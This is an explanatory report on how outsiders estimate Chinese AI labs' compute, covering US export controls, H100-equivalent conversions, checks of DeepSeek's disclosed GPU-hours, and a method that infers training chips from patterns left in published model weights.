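# Estimating Chinese AI Labs' Compute Holdings from Outside Evidence

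## What is counted, and why outsiders must estimate it

Chinese AI laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance rarely publish how many AI chips they have for training and running their models. Governments, investors and researchers therefore estimate the number from outside, and their estimates can differ widely. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention, two figures circulated for the lab's chips. One was 2,048, from DeepSeek's own paper, and the other was 50,000, about 24 times as many, from analysts and industry executives.

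Much of this gap exists because the two figures count different things. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips to train a single model, while people who cited 50,000 meant every chip available to the lab. Both figures could be correct, though either could be wrong.

### Five quantities

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The best-known kind is Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. At that price and power draw, 50,000 chips would cost $1.7 billion and need about 50 megawatts, which is why a large fleet tends to leave evidence even when its owner doesn't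 disclose it.

A figure for "a lab's chips" can refer to any of the following:

- The chips used in one training run. A lab sets aside part of its fleet for some weeks to train one model. Experiments, failed runs and the service to users need other chips, or the same chips at other times.
- The chips that the lab, or the group it belongs to, owns: its holdings. In a group like Alibaba or Tencent many of these serve cloud customers and never touch the lab's research.
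- The chips the lab can use, which are its holdings plus whatever it rents, in China or abroad. This is its access.
- The chips on order. An order may wait on a licence, on a factory or on a customs office, and some orders never arrive.
- The chips in the whole country. Even this depends on where one draws the border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to add up every source of supply, includes chips that Chinese firms reach over the internet, and more than a third of the computing power in its total sits abroad.

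Outsiders will underestimate a lab's compute if they treat the chips used in one training run as its whole fleet, and overestimate it if they count chips ordered as chips held. The second mistake has occurred several times in the history of US export controls.

### What could reach China legally, and when

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, its flagship chip since 2020, until October 2022. That month, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. The rule blocked sales to China of both the A100 and the H100, the first chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was just beginning to ship. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and the H800. According to ChinaTalk, these roughly matched the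 A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links, which kept them within the rule's limits.

In October 2023 BIS tightened its export rules. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the new rules targeted products Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old thresholds, and also restricted sales outside China to companies headquartered there. The rules made it illegal to export the A800 and H800. Nvidia then produced the H20, a Hopper chip that is much slower at arithmetic, and began shipping it in February 2024.

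By the time of the argument about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab could have legally imported A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s, each while export rules allowed it. An H100 in a Chinese data centre pointed to smuggling. In a claim that a lab has 50,000 chips, the type of chip therefore matters almost as much as the number.

According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that its H20 chip now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July 2025 it announced that the government would grant licences after all (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

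A larger opening for chip sales came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips such as AMD's MI325X. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap at half the quantity shipped to US customers, independent testing in the United States, and a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

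Companies can receive far fewer chips than their licences allow. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data cited by Reuters. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. In August *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company and added that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November a Reuters report, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, described about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Several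 large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, so an analyst who credited one of them with its full licensed allowance could have overestimated its H200 holdings by a factor of ten.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips in a Hong Kong warehouse have already reached China under US rules, even though Beijing does not count them as having entered the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In the method notes to its chip-sales data, Epoch AI assumes a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. At those prices, $2.4 billion buys roughly 80,000 to 110,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost between $13 billion and $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China,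 or the count may be too high.

Near the end of 2026, China was again mostly cut off from Nvidia's advanced AI chips, this time for several reasons. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason. Its Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300, on sale since late 2024 and mid-2025) were never approved for sale there (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), and by then Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation, Rubin.

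For most of these years, Chinese firms could remotely rent advanced chips from companies in Singapore and some of its neighbours, which could buy them without a licence. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licence rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers now need a licence when they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit measures arithmetic speed weighted by numerical precision, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also adds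 licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Why the labs say so little

Outsiders can only infer why labs keep quiet about their chips, but the incentives are fairly clear. Labs with smuggled chips have much the stronger reason, but disclosure can be legally awkward even for chips that a lab bought lawfully. US rules restrict the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, whatever the status of the individual chip. When the H20 licence rule appeared, Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, quoted a group which argued that a Tencent facility full of H20s was very likely in breach of these rules, and that the machine on which DeepSeek trained V3, which DeepSeek had described publicly, probably was too.

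Labs also take a risk by disclosing that they use Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman write that US controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world, so a company that adopts Huawei's chips risks American sanctions. Beijing, meanwhile, wants its technology companies to buy Chinese chips, so a lab gains little at home by advertising a large Nvidia fleet. Vanity or marketing also gives a lab reason to publish the size of a training run and leave out the rest of its compute, because a good model trained on few chips makes its engineers look clever.

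The companies that sell or rent computing power to Chinese labs also disclose little. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. Nvidia reports its revenue each quarter but does not consistently break it down by chip. Under the remote-access rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of checks on who owns a foreign data centre's customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This may change what the US government knows, but the rule does not require anyone to publish the records.

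### H100-equivalents

Fleets contain different chips, and a plain count treats old and new ones alike, so analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100, then multiply by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format common in AI work.) Most of the per-chip values below can be derived by dividing ChinaTalk's H100e totals by its chip counts.

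| Chip | Maker and generation | H100e per chip | Legal route into China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia, before Hopper | 0.32 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | Nvidia, Hopper | 1 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia, Hopper | 0.15 | February 2024 to April 2025, later by licence |
| H200 | Nvidia, Hopper | 1 | By licence, from December 2025 |
| B200 | Nvidia, Blackwell | about 2.5 | None |
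| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | Chinese product |

The conversion can change a claim completely. Fifty thousand H800s are 50,000 H100e. Fifty thousand H20s are 7,500.

These ratios compare rated peak speeds, which no chip sustains for long. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek that put the Ascend 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 77% in the table. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of these chips as 499,000 H100e, but at 60% they would come to 390,000. The B200's value also depends slightly on whether the chip is standalone or part of a GB200 system. On Blablová and Rahman's figures for 16-bit speed, a standalone B200 equals 2.3 H100s. It reaches 2.5 only with the 10% higher rating that Epoch AI gives the chip in a GB200 system, which is how it is usually bought.

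A more serious weakness is that H100e measures only arithmetic speed. The H800 scores a full 1 even though Nvidia reduced the speed of its links to other chips, and slower links slow down large training runs because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results.

The unit is most misleading for the H20. Training a model involves a great deal of arithmetic for each piece of data the chip fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and the H20, at 15%, is a poor training chip. Running a finished model (inference) depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. This is because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each word or fragment of a word it generates, and it does comparatively little arithmetic on each reading. Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it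 "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference".

Chinese buyers probably acquired about 1.5 million H20s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk. That is only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), but for a company serving a chatbot to the public, the same chips might do the work of well over a million H100s. The US government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because its April 2025 licence requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth and did not mention arithmetic speed.

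In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its work, reports as a first result that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most published estimates of Chinese compute still use H100 equivalents (H100e). They are best read as estimates of how much training the chips could support, and they tend to understate how many users an H20-heavy fleet can serve.

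### Ranges and simulations

Careful estimates come as a range. A 90% interval means the estimator sees a 90% chance that the true value lies within the range, a 5% chance that it lies below, and a 5% chance that it lies above. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so quoting only the median leaves out how uncertain the estimate is.

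Such ranges often come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The estimator assigns a spread of plausible values to each uncertain input, such as how many servers a smuggling ring moved and how many chips each one held. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the result. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for its smuggling estimate. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5% of results.

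The draws carry through the spreads that somebody chose and add no evidence, and the choice of spread can change the answer a good deal. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 was 240,000 H100e until US prosecutors brought a case over servers from the manufacturer Super Micro Computer. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. Adding ranges together also needs care. ChinaTalk's range for 2024 and 2025 combined, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, is the sum of the two low ends and the sum of the two high ends. That is right if an estimate that is too low for one year must be just as badly too low for the other. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range should be narrower.

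## What the laboratories' own papers disclose

DeepSeek has described its hardware in several papers, one of which gives the usually quoted figure of 2,048 chips. Together the papers account for about 12,000 chips by early 2025, six times that figure and about a quarter of 50,000. They also contain enough detail for an outsider to check whether the lab's claims about training are possible.

### The A100 cluster

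The largest part of DeepSeek's disclosed fleet is also the oldest. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe a cluster of 10,000 A100s built in 2021, when Chinese companies could still buy the chip legally. They count about 1,250 machines with eight chips each, and the network they describe is about the right size for that many. It has two halves with 800 ports each, and nearly 200 storage servers take up one port in each half, which leaves a little over 1,200 ports for the GPU machines.

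At 0.32 H100e per chip, the cluster comes to 3,200 H100e. Its actual capacity was somewhat lower because DeepSeek bought the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into a standard server slot. In DeepSeek's tests of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI work, this version ran at about 83% of the speed of the one in Nvidia's own servers.

### V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on newer chips, using 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Another 119,000 went into lengthening the texts the model could handle, and 5,000 into the final fine-tuning. DeepSeek repeated the count of 2,048 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper about hardware.

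Dividing 2.788 million hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. This fits the other figures in the report. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and DeepSeek wrote that each trillion took 3.7 days, so pre-training would have taken just under 55 days.

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. But the lab wrote of "our cluster", so it presumably owned the chips rather than renting them. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's release price of $34,000 each would have cost about $70 million.

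DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs, some of which the V3 report describes. For instance, before relying on 8-bit arithmetic for most of V3's training, the engineers trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens and compared the results with 16-bit training. The total also excludes the training of an R1-series model that DeepSeek used in fine-tuning V3.

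Outsiders don't know how much the omitted work cost, but the cluster gives a sense of scale. The V3 run used its 2,048 chips for less than a sixth of a year. Running the same chips for a full year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $36 million, more than six times the famous figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the V3 project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The estimates probably differ largely because they include different amounts of the lab's other work and hardware.

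### Checking the V3 claim

Checking whether 2.664 million GPU-hours could train a model like V3 requires the size of the model, the amount of training data and the speed of the chip.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), divided largely into blocks called experts, and it uses only some of the experts for any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active each time. For every token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

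6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.664 million GPU-hours equal 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and the H800 has the same arithmetic speed. So V3's training ran at about 35% of the 16-bit peak. An and colleagues call this ratio the standard measure of training efficiency.

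A utilisation of 35% is unremarkable for a large training run. Had the answer come out above 100%, the claim would have been false, and 80% would have been very hard to believe. DeepSeek also had more room than the 35% suggests, because it did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%. (The six-operation rule is approximate. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, so the true figures are somewhat higher.)

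The way DeepSeek divided the work also fits the chip count. The engineers split the model's layers into 16 stages and spread the experts in each stage over 64 chips, so a full set of experts takes 1,024 chips, and 2,048 chips hold exactly two sets. The layout would also fit 4,096 chips, which would hold exactly four.

The check is much better at exposing an impossibly small claim than a moderately understated one. If V3 had really taken twice as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported, utilisation would have been 17% of the 16-bit peak, which would be poor engineering but is possible. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model, but the check also relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens, which they cannot verify.

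The calculation also can't be used to distinguish H800s from H100s, since their peak speeds are the same. This matters because US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s, which it could not have bought legally. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s had arrived before US restrictions on them took effect. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only the H800s.

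V3's engineering provides some circumstantial evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. DeepSeek reported that the model's design would have left the chips spending about as much time exchanging data between machines as computing. Its engineers put great effort into making the two happen at once, and they limited each token to at most four machines. Slow links between chips are the H800's main handicap, so a team with H800s would focus on this problem. A team with H100s would also have gained from the work, though less. Traces in the published model weights may reveal more about the type of chip.

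The V3 figures are probably about right. Several numbers that DeepSeek could have got wrong independently are consistent with each other, and the lab did not need a larger cluster to train V3. At the same utilisation, 50,000 H800s would have finished the model's pre-training in 53 hours.

### R1 and the $294,000

R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, is V3's base model with further training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek first gave its cost that September, in documents that accompanied the version of the paper in the journal *Nature*. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same breakdown:

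| Stage | H800s | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a preliminary model | 512 | 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 total for R1 is added up correctly, but it covers only the training DeepSeek did on top of V3, its base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million more. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares the $294,000 with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million to train, but the DeepSeek equivalent of a foundation model is V3.

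The table also counts only H800 hours. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using A100s, and the table omits those hours. TechSpot described the mention of A100s as the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning them, although the Fire-Flyer paper had disclosed 10,000 a year earlier.

The R1 figure is harder to check than V3's. R1 was trained mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many answers to each question and DeepSeek's software rewarded the good ones. Chips spend much of their time in such training writing the answers, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the six-operation rule is a poor guide. The R1 run also adds little to a count of chips, because its 512 H800s may well have been a quarter of the V3 cluster.

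### The chips that answer users

DeepSeek also published one day's figures for the chips that run its finished models. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the lab's account, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* both include them. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, V3 and R1 together used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, this gives the daily cost of $87,072 that DeepSeek stated.

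By February 2025, DeepSeek was using as many as 278 machines, or 2,224 H800s, just to answer users. The lab's whole fleet must therefore have exceeded 2,048 chips by at least 176.

DeepSeek wrote that it ran the service on "all nodes" during the busy daytime hours and released some of them at night for research and training. Taken literally, that would mean the lab had only 2,224 H800s in total. The phrase more likely refers to the machines set aside for this service, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had no H800s left for training during the day.

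Adding the peak to the A100 cluster gives 12,224 chips, or about 5,400 H100e. This assumes that all the A100s were still running in 2025, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper shows only that some of them had been used for experiments. The total is a minimum for the lab's access, since any H20s or rented chips would add to it, and DeepSeek has never published a full inventory. A total of 50,000, or the fleet estimate of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is therefore compatible with these papers, but they provide no evidence for it.

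LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team of open-source developers replicated DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip machine could process 52,300 prompt tokens per second or generate 22,300 output tokens per second, with different machines assigned to each job. These rates provide another way to estimate a lab's chip count if its traffic is known. A machine generating output at full speed all day produces about 1.9 billion tokens, so a service that generates 100 billion tokens a day needs about 52 machines, or about 415 H100s, for output alone. It would need more machines to process prompts and to provide spare capacity for busy hours.

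### What newer reports contain

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4, its next major model, than about V3. The introduction to the V3 report had a table of GPU-hours and costs, and a later section described the cluster. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no such table, and the contents page lists no section on the cluster. The description of the training setup gives learning rates and batch sizes but not the type or number of chips.

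DeepSeek's V4 paper contains one clue about the lab's hardware. It reports tests of a new way of overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, so the lab evidently had access to some Ascends. But the reported speed gains were for running models, including during reinforcement learning, so the tests are weak evidence about which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

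Other Chinese companies have published scattered figures. Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 Kunlun P800s, a chip of its own design, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. The same article says that Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, used Chinese chips in training its Ling models and cut the cost of each trillion tokens by about 20%, but it doesn't give the number of chips.

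Papers about infrastructure can be more useful than papers about models, because engineers describing a network usually say how many chips it connects. In their survey of other companies' systems, An and colleagues mention a ByteDance cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs and a network that Alibaba built for training on H800s. Baidu's and ByteDance's numbers are each for a single cluster.

### From tokens to a chip count

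When a lab publishes only a model's size and the amount of training data, an outsider can run the V3 calculation backwards:

number of chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × length of the run)

An estimator can calculate the number of training operations from a model's parameter and token counts, but has to assume which chip the lab used, how efficiently, and for how long.

V3 is a good test of the formula because DeepSeek reported how many chips it used: 2,048 H800s. Suppose DeepSeek had published only the 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens. The run probably lasted no more than about five months, since the R1 paper gives V3's knowledge cutoff as July 2024 and the V3 report came out that December. For H800s, a run of 30 to 150 days and a utilisation of 25% to 45%, the formula gives between 570 and 5,100 chips. The reported number is within this range, but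 the top of the range is nine times the bottom.

For V4 the outsider really is in this position. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. If DeepSeek used H800s, it would have needed roughly this many:

| Share of 16-bit peak in use | 60-day run | 90-day run | 120-day run |
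|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7,600 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| 35% | 5,400 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 45% | 4,200 | 2,800 | 2,100 |

Uncertainty about the type of chip widens the range further. At the same utilisation, the 3,600 H800s in the middle of the table provide as much computing power as about 4,700 Ascend 910Cs or about 1,500 Nvidia B200s, which DeepSeek could not have imported legally.

An estimate in GPU-hours is more reliable because it doesn't require guessing how long the run lasted. At V3's utilisation, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours. V4-Flash, the smaller version, would add another 2 million.

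Both figures probably understate the compute used for V4, because they cover only pre-training. This omission hardly mattered for V3, since fine-tuning took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, put each through its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. A calculation based on parameters and pre-training tokens omits all of this, and it will miss a growing share of labs' compute as they devote more to these later stages.

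And like any count from a single run, the result puts no upper limit on the lab's fleet.

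## Traces of the training chips in published model weights

DeepSeek did not disclose which chips trained V4, and such omissions are common. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public signal of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analysed.

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method for inferring the type of chip used to train a model from the model's weights (its parameters), which anyone can download once a lab releases them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concludes that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have gained access to Blackwell chips and use them to create their models. US officials and journalists had already made this claim about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but without technical evidence.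 Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls* reports that DePue launched Unemployment Labs after leaving OpenAI earlier that year.

### How a chip leaves a pattern

Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers, a step called initialisation. An algorithm called Philox calculates these numbers from one starting number, the seed, so anyone who runs it with the same seed and settings gets the same numbers.

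Most developers who train on Nvidia chips use PyTorch, a free software library. A large model has billions of weights to fill, so PyTorch divides the work among many threads that run side by side on the chip. Each thread generates its own sequence of numbers and writes them into weights spaced at regular intervals.

DePue explains the consequence with a small example, repeated in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker puts three numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40 workers, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Someone who knows the worker's numbers can therefore work out how many workers there were from the numbers' positions.

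On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processors inside it, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For large sets of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Multiplying the two gives a different interval for each group of chips:

| Chips | Processors | Threads | Positions the first thread fills |
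|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

A block of fewer than 270,336 weights can't be used to identify the chip, because no thread would write more than one number and the block would look the same on all of these chips.

Training then changes most, but not all, of the starting values. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token it can read, and training generally adjusts a row only when its token appears in the text. Developers often reserve some tokens that never appear, and the rows for these can keep their original numbers. Other weights change during training but remain weakly correlated with their starting values.

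*SeedPrints*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, offers some independent support for the idea that initialisation leaves lasting traces. It found that a model's random starting values give it small biases that persist through training, but it used these biases to trace a model's ancestry, not its hardware.

### The search and the tests

DePue did not know the seeds or the chips, so he searched for both at once. He tried roughly six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, looking for one that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

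With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. This seems reasonable, even a little cautious, because under a normal distribution six trillion random attempts have only about a 0.4% chance of producing a match that good. The best match for each of the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average. Luck is not a plausible explanation for these results, but a mistake in the method still could be, which is why his tests on physical chips matter.

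The most convincing of these tests compares DeepSeek-V3 with V4-Flash. DePue found that DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so he could run unmodified PyTorch with that seed on an H100 and on a B300 and compare the results. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 of the starting values that survive in V3, and the B300 failed to, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. (That number is eight times 7,168, the length of V3's row for each token, so the values probably come from eight unused tokens.)

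V4-Flash gave the opposite result. The B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of the preserved rows. Since the seed was the same, the difference must have come from the layout. When DePue changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared.

He also rented a GB200 and used it to reproduce all 13 surviving rows that he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

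The V3 result agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but it can't rule out H100s. As Mahadik of The Indian Express notes, the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern.

DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training chips, and the results matched the disclosures in every case. A method that was wrong more than 12% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

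### Which models match Blackwell

Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips:

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Chip used for a physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | GB200 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None |
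| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None |

Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, and a model keeps the traces it inherits, so the six matches are not six independent pieces of evidence. DeepSeek's two models match different groups of chips, which suggests that the lab had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

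Most of an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, matches Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added that part to an existing model after gaining access to Blackwell chips.

The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report. These companies could still have Blackwells and use them to answer users, rent them out to cloud customers, or train models whose weights they never publish. By contrast, Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI.

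DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have initialised the model with different software or a different type of chip, or it may have erased the traces. In February 2026, a US official said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of its American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

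A lab could erase the clearest traces without much effort by overwriting the rows for unused tokens before releasing a model, or avoid them by generating the starting values on a CPU. The fainter traces elsewhere in the weights would take more effort to remove, unless the lab had planned for this before training. Now that DePue has published the method, labs with something to hide have a reason to remove the traces, so the lack of a Blackwell pattern in a future model will be weaker evidence that the lab didn't use Blackwell chips than it is for models released before November 2026.

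### From initialisation to training

DePue's method identifies the chip that generated the starting values, but the lab could have trained the model on a different one. He wrote that the match "supports, without proving" the inference that the lab also used Blackwells for training.

The inference is reasonable because engineers usually initialise a model on the machines that will train it, and doing otherwise requires an extra step. The 24 models with known hardware also support it, since the training chips their developers disclosed matched those DePue inferred from the starting values. But developers who disclose their hardware have no reason to disguise it, so they may not be a good guide to how a lab with banned chips behaves.

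DeepSeek may also have used Blackwells for only part of the training. It had access to some Ascends, so it could have initialised the model on Blackwells and done some of the later training on Ascends without changing the starting values.

DePue found one alternative to Blackwell, AMD's MI300X, that could produce the same patterns. The MI300X has 304 processors, which AMD calls compute units. DePue reproduced both Blackwell layouts on a physical MI300X by leaving only 148 or 152 of its compute units active.

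DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes calculate slightly different starting values, and he found 377 preserved values for which their results differ. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly.

He could not run this check successfully for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because a lab would have to configure every chip in the cluster that initialised the model in the same unusual way. The argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the four models that match the GB200 or GB300. A lab has no obvious reason to activate exactly 148 of 304 processors, but it could arrive at 152 by splitting each chip in half. Even so, there's no sign that these labs used AMD chips in this way. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell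 Chips* points out that the US also restricts exports of the AMD hardware to China, so using it would not make the labs' access to advanced chips much less awkward.

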